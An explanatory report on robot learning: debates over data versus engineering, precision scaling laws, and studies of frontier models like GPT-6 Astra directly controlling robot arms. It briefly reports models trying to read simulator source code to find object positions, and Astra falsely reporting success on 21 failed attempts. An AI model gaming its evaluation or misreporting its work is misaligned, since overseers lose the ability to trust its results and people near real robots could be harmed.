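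The number of possible movements or sentences is a poor guide to how much data a learner needs, though Goldberg is right that there are more possible movements. There are about 10⁸⁶ possible sequences of twenty words, and language models learned to write sensible ones from a tiny fraction of them because language is full of patterns. Hand movements have patterns too, since fingers mostly move together, but how many examples it takes to find them is still an open question.

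### The Science Robotics debate

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues published a version of it in Science Robotics as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025), alongside Goldberg's editorial. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes what each speaker argued.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that equations work well in controlled settings, but that no model from first principles can capture folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers used to program. Yet Tedrake had earlier objected that wholly end-to-end robots give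 up the rigour of classical robotics.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about safety, because a system that nobody understands may work well until it suddenly fails. Billard argued that robotics differs from language because real data are scarce and tasks vary endlessly. Park said that engineers can use principles such as the laws of motion to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted to combine models with learning from data. In his examples, robots that had learned only from raw data struggled with unusual cases that a model that included some physics could anticipate.

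The two sides disagreed less than the format suggests. Tedrake said afterwards that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that nobody has settled which should lead. Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and expects learning without physical models to prove the better approach in the end. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a post on the blog It Can Think by a writer who used to favour planning and modular designs, also says that data will solve robotics "eventually". All three can agree on where robotics will end up, which leaves open how to get robots working before the data exist.

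Goldberg proposes starting with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", which includes methods such as inverse kinematics, Kalman filters and model predictive control. Combined with learning, these methods can make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then records data as it works, and the data help improve it and extend it to a related task. Goldberg gives Waymo's taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters as examples. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels, about one every seven seconds of recorded time. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people step in to help. Ambi has since used the data for a second skill, stacking parcels.

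This plan aims to move robots from "network plus engineering" closer to "network plus software". Goldberg has a financial interest in it, but Ambi's data do exist. However, neighbouring tasks may be too different for robots to progress from one to the next. Understanding AI explains that companies deploy robots where the work varies too much for ordinary automation but not too much for current AI. The robots that earn money therefore tend to collect data on a narrow range of work. At a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a robot made by Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, and Galbot had to train it on every new product. Even a million hours of this work would provide no data on handling buttons, eggs or shoelaces.

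Levine also expects working robots to improve themselves with the data they collect, but he appears to expect faster progress than Goldberg does. His median estimate for robots that run a household by themselves is 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoid robots would not match their makers' claims even within ten years.

### Sources of robot data

Teleoperation gives the cleanest data, because the computer records every joint angle together with the camera images. It is slow and tedious, but it has become much cheaper. A four-armed kit based on ALOHA, a design from 2023, costs a little over $30,000, which is about what a single research arm used to cost. Laboratories have also pooled their recordings. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known collection, contains over a million runs from 22 types of robot. But each recording shows the movement of one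 robot's body, and a different robot may not be able to make the same movement.

Simulation can produce almost unlimited data, but small errors in simulating friction or the shape of a fingertip matter far more for holding a glass than for walking. Goldberg says a difference of less than a millimetre can determine whether a robot carries the glass or drops it. Mixing simulated runs with real ones helps. It Can Think describes an NVIDIA project in which researchers used ten real demonstrations of a task to produce 1,000 simulated ones. This works only as well as the simulator handles the objects involved, and cloth and food are among the hardest to simulate.

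People have also filmed an enormous amount of manual work. By Goldberg's count, YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. But to learn by imitation, a policy needs a record of the action taken at each moment as well as what the camera saw, and video supplies only the images. Karcini and colleagues describe methods that compare each frame with the next and infer a hidden action that would explain the change, such as "the lid turned to the left". Someone still has to translate that action into joint movements for a particular robot. The video also doesn't show how hard the person gripped the lid, and recovering exact finger positions from a flat image is an unsolved problem.

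Gloves, handheld grippers and wearable sensors can record some of what video leaves out. With the Universal Manipulation Interface, a person does the task using a handheld robot-style gripper with a camera on it, so no robot is needed. Rus's laboratory fits volunteers with sensors while they chop vegetables and pour liquids, and records their gaze and fingertip pressure as well as their movements. However, people have to wear or carry the equipment, and a human hand can do things that a two-fingered gripper can't.

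World models can generate training scenes without a robot or a hand-built simulator, and some also predict the robot's actions along with the images. But a generated scene can look right and be physically wrong. If a plate in a generated video slides when it should have tipped over, a policy trained on that video learns to act as if the plate will slide.

Finally, working robots produce data as a by-product. Goldberg notes that industry saves little of it, partly because much of it is repetitive. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues argue in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) that quantity is the wrong target. They consider a recording useful if it captures the task, the robot's body, the surroundings and a measured outcome. They add that a failure can be worth keeping if the recording shows what caused it. They are building test rooms to collect such data but have not yet shown by experiment that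 robots learn more from it.

### How much more data helps

A scaling law is a formula that relates a system's performance to the amount of data, computation or network size. Such laws let developers of language models predict the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it. An earlier study found that a robot's success in new surroundings follows a power law in the number of environments and objects in its training data. Adding new settings helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same ones. Holson told Scientific American that, as a rule of thumb, each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data.

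Variety is only part of manual skill, and precision turns out to follow a harsher law. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated arm learn tasks such as putting a square peg into a square hole, using between a few hundred and a few thousand demonstrations. They trained more than 100 policies and varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm. For each gap, the success rate SR depended on the number of demonstrations N as

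log(1 − SR) = a log N + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The more negative a is, the faster failures disappear as data accumulate. With a 10 mm gap, a was −0.72, so halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.72), or about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. With a 4 mm gap, a was −0.19, and halving it would take about 38 times as many, if the trend continues beyond the amounts they tested.

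To reach a fixed success rate with a required precision of P millimetres, the number of demonstrations was

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where m and n are again fitted constants and c is a limit that the system cannot pass. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound. For the standard set-up, c was 2.35 mm. Going from a 5 mm gap to a 4 mm one raises m / (P − c) by 0.23m, and going from 4 mm to 3 mm raises it by 0.93m, about four times as much. Because this is a logarithm, the difference is enormous. If the first step takes ten times the data, the second takes more than ten thousand times as much again.

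More data alone would never get this system below 2.35 mm, but other changes moved that limit. Removing the camera on the arm's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm. Better demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator, a program, paused at the hole to make small corrections, and the images did not show which stage the policy was copying. A program that went straight in missed about half the time when the gap was 5 mm, but its successful runs were easier to learn from. Varying the objects and their positions less lowered the limit to 1.00 mm but made the skill narrower.

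These results come from simulation and from one learning method, in which the policy only copies demonstrations. The limit is an extrapolation, since Xu and colleagues tested nothing tighter than 4 mm. A real keyhole is much tighter, and Physical Intelligence's robot has put a key in a lock using cameras alone, so 2.35 mm is not a limit on learned robots in general. The more useful finding is that c depends on the sensors and the demonstrations. Near that limit, a team would gain more from a better camera than from another million recordings, which is an argument for "network plus engineering". Conventional controllers have long reached high precision without training data when engineers could model the parts exactly.

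### Holson's two lists

Holson's chores, the "Humanoid Olympics" of September 2025, are the best-known test of whether a general robot model can learn new manual tasks with little extra work. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence reported its results after about three and a half months. Understanding AI counts ten of the fifteen tasks as done, and Scientific American counts eleven. The counts probably differ because the robot peeled the orange with a forbidden tool.

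The ten tasks included getting through a self-closing door, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a dog-poop bag. To learn to turn a sock inside out, the robot needed 176 successful examples, about eight hours of recordings. It took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. The 52% average success rate somewhat understates the robot's ability, because an average attempt got 72% of the way through. But 52% is still very low for anything longer than one chore. If the robot had to do five such tasks and each succeeded independently 52% of the time, it would finish all five about 4% of the time.

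Holson was most surprised that the robots had no force sensors. He had thought that spreading peanut butter or inserting a key would require them. The robot instead uses a camera near its fingers to track how the knife bends and the bread squashes. Here, more demonstrations made up for the missing sensors, contrary to what the peg experiment would suggest. Nobody knows whether they would also do so in tasks where a camera can't see what is happening.

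In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. Two of the tasks, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, count as long, though neither takes a person more than five minutes. About seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the tasks on the list. Longer chores require more memory as well as more reliability. A robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far more than a model can consider at once, and Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember up to 15 minutes by writing text summaries of what it has seen.

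The number of examples a robot needs per task may be falling fast. In August 2026, the startup Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon claimed the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) get reusable skills from a few demonstrations by letting GPT-6 Astra direct the robot, with no further training. If these claims hold up on tasks that outsiders choose, teaching a robot a chore will take minutes instead of a working day. Developers would still need large datasets, since a model presumably learns a new task quickly only because it has already seen many others.

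Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, says that getting robots to cope with a new background is basically solved, at least for his company. He says it is still difficult, for example, for a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip to do the same with a backpack that has buckles.

### Figure's test in unfamiliar homes

Figure's earlier Helix models learned from recordings made in the places where the robots would work. In October 2026, the company announced Helix 2.5, which it says can apply its skills in unfamiliar homes. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure tested the model in 30 homes around San Francisco without collecting data there beforehand. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. They completed the whole task 56% of the time, compared with 8% for an otherwise identical system without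 the new training on human activity. Helix 2.5 also needed half as much task-specific data as the previous version did for a comparable behaviour.

The comparison with 8% is the most informative part because it isolates the effect of the data. It resembles Physical Intelligence's comparison, in which a model without earlier robot training never completed a chore. But both tests come from companies that sell the approach. Fox mentions no outside test, and gives neither the number of attempts nor the time the robots took. The robots had also practised these kinds of chores elsewhere, so only the homes were new. Making a bed is also on Holson's second list, though Fox doesn't say whether Figure followed his rules.

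Figure's training data come from Index, a collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Index grows by about 2,100 years of recordings per year and would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about half a century. Figure still has to turn the recorded human movements into robot movements. The company reports that its model improved consistently as Index grew, but the model tidied only 56% of the rooms.

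## Can a general-purpose language model run a robot it was never trained on?

The robots in Figure's and Physical Intelligence's tests had learned from many hours of recorded physical work. In 2026, several research groups connected frontier models, most often GPT-6 Astra, to robot arms without such training and let the models direct the movements from camera images. In simulation, Astra beat most policies trained on robot data. If the same holds for real work, robots may need much less data than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

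Earlier language models gave little reason to expect that they could run a robot. Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task — but nails Robin Williams impression* describes a test in which several of them ran an office robot. When the battery ran low and the robot could not dock, Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled its internal log with lines such as "INITIATE ROBOT EXORCISM PROTOCOL!" The researchers concluded that language models could make high-level decisions, but that this did not mean they could operate a robot.

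### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

In the oldest design, the model picks from ready-made skills, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup", or writes a short program that calls them. HomeBody, a September 2026 project from Stanford and Caltech, gives the model five engineered skills and a scanned replica of the room. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing robot agents, also uses skills. A path planner finds the robot's route, and a solver works out where the robot should stand and how to bend its arm. The hand only has to close on a grasp point marked on the object, and the simulation leaves out low-level control. A high score on *HomeLoop* would show good planning, but the test doesn't measure grip or balance.

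A language model can also supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) or another learned policy, deciding when the policy should act, for how long, and what to do if something goes wrong. The policy supplies the movements, so the combined system still depends on robot data.

Under direct control, the model outputs the movements itself, usually as a position and angle for the gripper and a command to open or close it. Conventional software then computes the joint angles by inverse kinematics and drives the motors. Direct control is the best test of whether general ability carries over to physical skill, because the model chooses the movements without a skill library or a robot-trained network.

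### A virtual gripper

OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world at using a computer (*GPT-6 Astra*). Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) turned robot control into a computer-use task in *VIA*.

Their interface shows the model two camera feeds and a 3D picture of the table with a virtual gripper. The model can point at a spot to read its coordinates, click to place the virtual gripper about 7 cm from an object, and then shift or turn it. After every change, the model gets a new screenshot. The real gripper stays still until the model approves the position, and then a simple controller moves it there in a straight line. Picking up a cube takes at least four commands: move above it, descend, close the gripper and lift.

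The Stanford team tested this on six simulated tasks with one arm. The arm had to turn a stove knob, open the middle drawer of three, put a bowl in the exact centre of a plate, fit a square nut over a peg, arrange seven coloured blocks into a rainbow, and build a T from three blocks. Each model had ten attempts per task, with the objects in different places each time. An attempt could last up to an hour, or two hours for the rainbow, though most successful ones finished much sooner. In a comparison condition, the models received the same images and depth data but had to send each command to the controller without first trying it on the virtual gripper.

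| Model | Success with virtual gripper | Success without it | Cost per success, with virtual gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38% | 7% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 25% | $2.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 93% | $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 7% | $11.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85% | 23% | $16.30 |

The costs leave out failed attempts, so the weaker models were more expensive to use than the table suggests.

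The virtual gripper nearly tripled Sol's success rate but made little difference to Astra, which failed four more times in 60 attempts without it, a gap that could be chance. A weaker model apparently needs to see its misjudgements before the robot acts on them, while Astra makes fewer. In this test, a better model made most of the software's help unnecessary, but on ARC-AGI-3 a better harness still made a large difference to Astra.

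The stronger models did better on the T-shaped tower because they placed the blocks more precisely, which is closer to manual skill than to reasoning. Every model worked out that turning the bottom block by 45 degrees would give the two upper blocks more support. But the upper blocks had to land within about 8 mm of the right place, which Astra managed in all ten attempts and Sol in three out of ten.

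Even after 60 successes in 60 attempts, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. Most of the tasks come from public test suites, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on the suites' code or on other robot data. The experiment can't rule this out, so "never trained on" means only that the researchers added no robot training of their own. They also had to block access to files, because some models tried to read the simulator's source code to find the objects' exact positions.

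For the real-world trials, Hu and colleagues connected Astra to a Stretch 4, a commercial robot with a wheeled base and one telescoping arm. Its head-mounted laser scanner measured depth at only scattered points, so the model worked from flat camera images with the virtual gripper drawn on top. The robot had to pull a lamp chain, put a toy lion from a shelf into a drawer, fold a towel, wipe a mark off a table and open a basket. It succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, failing once when it grabbed the lamp's stem instead of the chain, probably because both are silver.

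Some of the model's behaviour was quite flexible. In the shelf task, it had to keep track of where the drawer was after it had left the camera's view. In one attempt at wiping the table, the mark did not come off while the gripper held the wipe, so the model dropped the wipe and pushed it around with the gripper closed. But 25 attempts are too few to establish reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 85% would do this well about 9% of the time.

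### Which parts of the harness matter

In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Wu, Liao and colleagues kept Astra as the main model and changed the software around it, called the harness. They tested it on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. Their final system succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for SenseNova-RoboRSI, the strongest earlier system in their comparison, and 42.9% for the best policy trained on robot data. SenseNova-RoboRSI also runs on Astra, so the new system's 26-point lead over it comes from the harness, not a better model.

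To find out what helped, they ran 20 of the tasks three times under each setting. They changed one thing at a time and usually kept the best setting for the next comparison, so the starting points differ from row to row.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Send images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 65.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove the wrist camera's view | 65.0% | 30.0% |
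| Forbid inverse kinematics, so the model must work out joint angles itself | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Have the model specify every frame of a movement instead of a target position | 58.3% | 40.0% |
| Let the model hand control to a VLA | 90.0% | 58.3% |
| Let the model revise a VLA's proposed actions | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The third row supports the view that robots need control theory, since success fell by more than half without inverse kinematics, a standard part of it. But the researchers did not have to add inverse kinematics themselves. When they asked for joint angles and allowed its use, Astra often wrote code to do the calculation, drawing on what it already knew. It produced the angles directly only about 30% of the time, mostly for simple or repeated movements.

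Sensing made a large difference too. Removing the wrist camera lowered performance by 35 percentage points. Sharper images also improved performance, and they didn't require a better camera. 640 × 360 pixels is a low resolution by current standards, and the model had been getting less detail because of a choice in the harness software.

Wu and colleagues also asked Astra to estimate the 3D positions of objects. With the sharpest images and the most reasoning, its median error was 7 cm, or 5.5 cm after the gripper had moved closer. Those errors are far too large for picking up a cup on the first try. In the recordings, Astra typically moved the gripper near the object, missed, and corrected until the grasp worked. VIA's interface let the same model read a point's coordinates from depth data, which may explain how it placed blocks to within 8 mm.

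The robot succeeded in 65% of trials without extra help, 60% when the model was given twelve written tips (such as using small movements near objects) drawn from earlier failures, and 61.7% with a separate planning stage. Both drops could be due to chance, but they fit Sutton's view that added knowledge becomes less useful as the general method improves.

The final recipe includes a VLA whose proposals Astra revises, so the result on all 120 tasks does not purely test a model without robot training. On the 20 tasks, however, the VLA raised success by only four runs in 60, so it probably accounts for little of the total. In real trials, the harness succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 of 20 for the researchers' starting setup. It stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, but turned on the small tap of a toy sink in only two of five attempts. It put flowers in a vase in three of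 five attempts, with the camera on the tilted wrist hardly able to see the opening.

### Where direct control fails

In the RoboLab comparison, the policies trained on robot data had no training on the test tasks. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with stronger competitors, eight policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the 26 test tasks. Astra got one annotated demonstration per task and some general advice, such as lifting an object 1 cm to check the grip. Astra and the policies all controlled a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base, using ordinary camera images without depth measurements.

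Astra came third overall. The winner, OpenWAM-α, is a world action model, which predicts upcoming camera images along with the robot's actions.

| Tasks | Astra, direct control | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| Short | 73.2% | 65.9% |
| Long | 27.3% | 47.6% |
| High precision | 11.3% | 32.5% |

Astra did best when the hard part was recognising the right object. It found a thin bookmark on a cluttered desk and placed it on an open book in 90% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best trained policy. It also outperformed every trained policy when the researchers varied the objects, backgrounds and wording of the instructions all at once, succeeding 46.2% of the time.

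Astra succeeded in 20% of attempts at putting a peg in a hole and 10% at tightening a nut. In every failed attempt, it brought the part to within a few millimetres of the right position but then failed to insert or thread it. OpenWAM-α did not do well on high-precision tasks either, despite training on thousands of demonstrations.

The researchers also traced many failures in long tasks to slow feedback. Astra received new images only after each command had finished, and a typical command ran for 1.6 seconds of simulated time. If a bottle tipped over during a command, the arm carried on with it. In 19 of 20 attempts at a task with three detergent bottles, Astra knocked over or dropped at least one bottle, then spent much of its remaining time picking bottles up again.

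In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) examined individual actions across 12 sets of tests. They had the model state its aim before each action, such as "grasp the eraser", and judged the action against it. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the tests. Three in five failed grasps happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side.

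Half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action, and Astra eventually recovered from 58% of its failures. This is an advantage over policies that only copy demonstrations, which can fail to recover from a single mistake. But Astra recovered from only about a third of its failures to line things up precisely, and more tries did not help much. A robot can also try again after dropping a block, but usually not after dropping a wine glass, because the glass is likely to break.

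These action-level results depend on automated judgments by Astra itself. On a sample of 400 actions, its judgments of the outcome matched those of human annotators 79% of the time. Du and colleagues report over 90% agreement after the annotators looked again at the disputed cases, but by then the annotators had seen the model's explanation, which may have influenced them.

### Leaving the movements to a trained policy

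One response is to let the language model recognise and plan, and let a trained policy handle the contact. The two studies that tried this found opposite effects on success rates. In Embo-Harness, giving Astra the option of handing over to a VLA made it faster but cut success from 90% to 58.3%. In EBench, giving it a trained policy raised success from 46.7% to 53% or 56%, depending on the policy, and more than halved the tokens used per success.

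The likely reason is that the helpers differed in quality. The EBench policies had been trained on the test tasks, whereas no VLA in the RoboLab comparison succeeded more than 28% of the time. In both studies, Astra judged this poorly and handed over most of the work even on tasks where the policy rarely succeeded by itself. In Embo-Harness, it did much better when it had to check each proposed action before the robot carried it out.

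The handovers also caused trouble in EBench. Astra could choose when the policy ran but could not give it a smaller goal, such as "only open the door", because the policy always followed the instruction for the whole task. When Astra took back control, it often failed to keep the robot's grip on what it was holding. Yao and colleagues found that the combined system did worse than it would have done by using whichever of the two was better at each task. Better coordination, which is a software problem, could shrink that gap, but it would not be enough for the high-precision tasks, because neither Astra nor the policy was good at them.

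### Unsafe movements

Success rates do not measure how safely a robot reaches its goal. In 31 of the 510 EBench attempts under direct control, Astra's commands turned a wrist by 90 degrees or more within 0.8 seconds. A joint moved faster than about 140 degrees a second in 169 of the attempts. On a real robot, such movements could damage the motors or make the robot hit something. The trained policy π0.5 never turned a wrist that far that quickly when it was in control.

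Astra chooses only where the gripper should end up, and neither it nor the inverse kinematics accounts for how violently the arm must move to get there. Astra also sent one arm towards targets under the table and behind the robot's base while trying to recover a fallen apple. In the dishwasher task, a bowl slipped from one gripper while the other was opening the door.

A separate safety program could cap the arm's speed and keep it within a safe area, but the program couldn't detect whether a cup is full or whether the gripper is holding it firmly enough.

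The model also ended 21 failed attempts by reporting success, including seven in the dishwasher task when the door was still open. These false reports are harmless in a simulator, but if the robot were operating a real gas cooker, someone would have to check its work.

### How much of the skill comes from the model?

VIA supports the view that general progress in AI brings physical skill with it. Success rose from 38% to 100% across the three OpenAI models, which used the same interface and controller, without any robot training by the researchers. A test with so few tasks could exaggerate the trend, but EBench also supports this view. In EBench, a general model given one demonstration per task outperformed six of eight policies trained on thousands of demonstrations. Better general models have evidently reduced the amount of robot data that developers need.

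People who think robots need more than machine learning can reply that all of these systems used conventional controllers. The model never had to balance the robots, which stood on wheels or were fixed in place, and it did not control the motors. It did much worse when it had to choose joint angles without inverse kinematics.

That reply rules out "network only", but it is weaker against "network plus software". Inverse kinematics and a controller that moves a gripper to a target are standard components that engineers can reuse for many tasks. Hu and colleagues used a commercial robot and added an interface, which is a harness in the ordinary sense, so their real trials are evidence that "network plus software" can do some household tasks, though slowly. Systems built on purpose-made skills, such as HomeBody's, belong under "network plus engineering".

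Better models might also solve the last few millimetres of positioning, but the evidence is mixed. On VIA's tower task, moving from Sol to Astra raised success from 30% to 100%, yet Astra did badly on inserting and threading in EBench. Depth sensing may explain the difference, because VIA's simulated cameras measured depth perfectly and EBench's did not measure it. If so, a better sensor would help as much as a better model. Giving Astra depth data on EBench's precision tasks would test this.

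These experiments have almost no bearing on office work. They reuse skills that models had already learned for computers, so a model's failure at a peg task does not imply that it would fail at spreadsheet work.

### What simulated tabletops leave out

Most of the evidence comes from simulations that pause while the model computes its next action. *LIVIN* (2026), for example, tests Astra this way on a simulated humanoid in digital copies of real homes. A real humanoid could not wait like that unless a fast controller kept it upright. Even a robot on wheels would have to deal with things that move during the pause, such as a rolling orange or a child walking past.

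The definition of physical generality also includes speed. With the best settings in Embo-Harness, the harness took 14.8 minutes for tabletop tasks that a person could probably do in well under a minute. Planning the next movement while the arm was still completing the last one did not help, because Astra was bad at predicting where the arm would be.

Faster models will reduce the delay, and there may be a way to avoid it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a slow model could produce demonstrations for training a small, fast policy. If that worked, general models would supply the robot data that people now collect by hand, and the result would still be machine learning. However, the small policy could learn only what the slow model can demonstrate. Hu and colleagues say their system can't do tasks such as catching a ball, so it couldn't demonstrate the egg catch on Holson's second list either.

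Unlike real ones, simulated cups do not crack and simulated grippers do not wear out. Simulators also model contact poorly, and contact is where Astra fails most often, so the simulated success rates are least trustworthy for the tasks that are still unsolved. The real trials in VIA and Embo-Harness avoid this problem, but together they include only 45 attempts at nine tasks. The researchers chose all nine tasks, and a two-fingered gripper can do all of them.

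## Do hands, touch sensors and durability limit what better software can do?

The two-fingered gripper dates from the mid-1960s. Brooks says it is still the most common robot hand because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. If general manual work needs better hands, "network plus software" would fall short of physical generality however good the software became. This limit would not apply to work done through a computer.

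### What touch supplies

Brooks's 2025 essay on dexterity makes the best-known case that robots need a much richer sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond mainly to changes in pressure, while others keep firing as long as the pressure lasts. One kind detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip in time. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and tension, so people can feel how hard they are pushing.

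Brooks cites as evidence two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

A robotics researcher who commented on the essay was struck that the woman, who had relied on touch all her life, needed only about 20 seconds to find a way of managing without it. He expected that with more practice she would do about as well without touch as with it. His group's soft robot hands can handle objects for long periods without sensors because the material gives way where necessary. He still agreed with Brooks that dexterity will ultimately require sensing.

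One person lighting one match can't settle this, especially since she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and could see what she was doing. Brooks gives a better argument in his reply to another reader, who had mentioned a law clerk born without a sense of touch. He says that nobody without touch can reach into a bag, tell the objects inside apart and pull out the right one. Vision can partly replace touch when the hands are in view, but not when they are inside a bag.

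### Recording the wrong data

Robot companies mostly record how hands move and leave out what they feel. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did jobs such as folding a T-shirt. In teleoperation, the operator feels little or nothing through the controls and so can't demonstrate how to use touch. Holson, whose criticisms Brooks quotes, guesses from videos that robots trained this way are precise to within 1 to 3 cm, which is good enough for handling towels.

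Brooks prefers an experiment from MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. When the person moves a finger, the robot's finger moves too. Sensors on the robot hand record contact, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints.

Another reader objected that sceptics used to say the same about language, which models then learned from text alone. The comparison is imperfect because text contains examples of exactly what a language model has to produce, while video doesn't record how hard a hand grips. Some forces are visible indirectly, though, which is how Physical Intelligence's robot could spread peanut butter without force sensors.

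Brooks told one reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." That is too strong for chores in which a camera can see the contact. His claim in another reply that ordinary cameras alone will not be enough is easier to defend. Figure, one of the two companies he criticised for relying on video, has since included touch readings in Helix 02.

### The teleoperation test

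The main reply to Brooks proposes a test in which a person controls the robot. If the person can do a task through the robot, its body is good enough for that task, and if it then fails at the task autonomously, the software must be what is lacking. In the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one participant argues that if cheap software could control a robot as well as a person can, there would be billions of robots within a few years.

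Robots pass this test on a fair number of tasks. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them, so Understanding AI concludes that tending a bar was beyond the software but not the hardware. Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas'ın yeni ellerini tanıttı* reports that Atlas, which recently got new hands, moved two golf balls around in one hand by itself but needed a remote operator's help to use a drill. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that any chore longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone, and that customers can book a 1X employee to control it remotely.

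These successes don't show that the bodies are as good as human ones. Fernando Flores, who trains robots at the San Francisco startup Encord, can spend eight hours a day operating a pair of robot arms to pour coffee, and he still often spills it, according to World Journal's *機器人學家務仍靠真人手把手教 操控員正努力蒐集數據*. Another company, Gatsby, had an operator in Mexico clean an American home through a robot, but its co-founder says controlling the hands precisely enough to grasp things is very difficult. TWIST, which lets an operator control a humanoid's whole body, worked well until the motors overheated, typically after 5 to 10 minutes. None of these reports compares the operator's speed with that of a person using bare hands.

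Failures are harder to interpret than successes. When Flores spills coffee, the cause may be the robot arm, the controls or the fact that he can't feel the pot. An autonomous robot could send touch readings straight to its network, even if no operator ever felt them. Software can also repeat a movement faster than the person who demonstrated it, as Atlas's learned policy did. A robot's body can therefore do at least as much as an operator gets it to do.

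Surgery shows how high that minimum can be. For more than twenty years, surgeons have cut and stitched through robots such as the da Vinci, mostly without feeling the forces on the instruments. They learn to judge tension by watching the tissue and thread. But the instruments are made for surgery, staff change them during the operation, and the manufacturer limits how many times a hospital can reuse each one. Robotic surgery is good evidence for "network plus engineering", but it doesn't show that a household robot's hands are good enough for general work.

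### Why remote labour is still rare

One objection to the teleoperation test is that if robot bodies were good enough, companies would already be paying people in poor countries to do manual work in rich ones by remote control, and hardly any do. There were a few exceptions by 2026, such as Gatsby's cleaning job and the small fleets of delivery vehicles that workers in low-wage countries oversee, according to Hindustan Times. But most of the operators in these reports were recording training data. Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley teaching humanoids* (2026) reports that Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for such data, which is far more than a customer would pay for an hour of the recorded work, such as pouring coffee.

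Slow robots could explain much of the rest. NEO is also available for $499 a month, or about $3 an hour if it works 160 hours. Suppose an operator costs another $5 an hour. At human speed, the total of about $8 an hour would be cheap by American standards. At a quarter of human speed, the robot takes four hours to do an hour's work, so that work costs about $32. If software replaced the operator at almost no cost, the same work would cost about $12.

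The operator's wage and the robot's speed are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out repairs and supervision. But it shows that a robot too slow for remote labour can still be worth using once the software is good enough. The rarity of remote labour is therefore evidence against the claim that robot bodies match human ones, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they are useful.

### Hands in 2026

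An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times claims that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as a human hand. 1X goes further in *NEO's Hands* (2026), saying that with NEO's new hands, data is the only barrier to what the robot can do. Each hand has 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, including three at the wrist, compared with roughly two dozen in a human hand.

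Such a hand is hard to build because fingers have little room for motors. It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* explains that motors strong enough for a firm grip don't normally fit inside them, and that smaller ones need more gearing. As in a robot's legs, high gearing makes it hard to measure outside forces at the motor. 1X puts the motors in the forearm, where they pull the fingers with tendons at gear ratios of about 5 to 15. The company says NEO can pick coins out of a wallet and zip up a jacket. It gives no success rates and doesn't say whether a person was controlling the robot.

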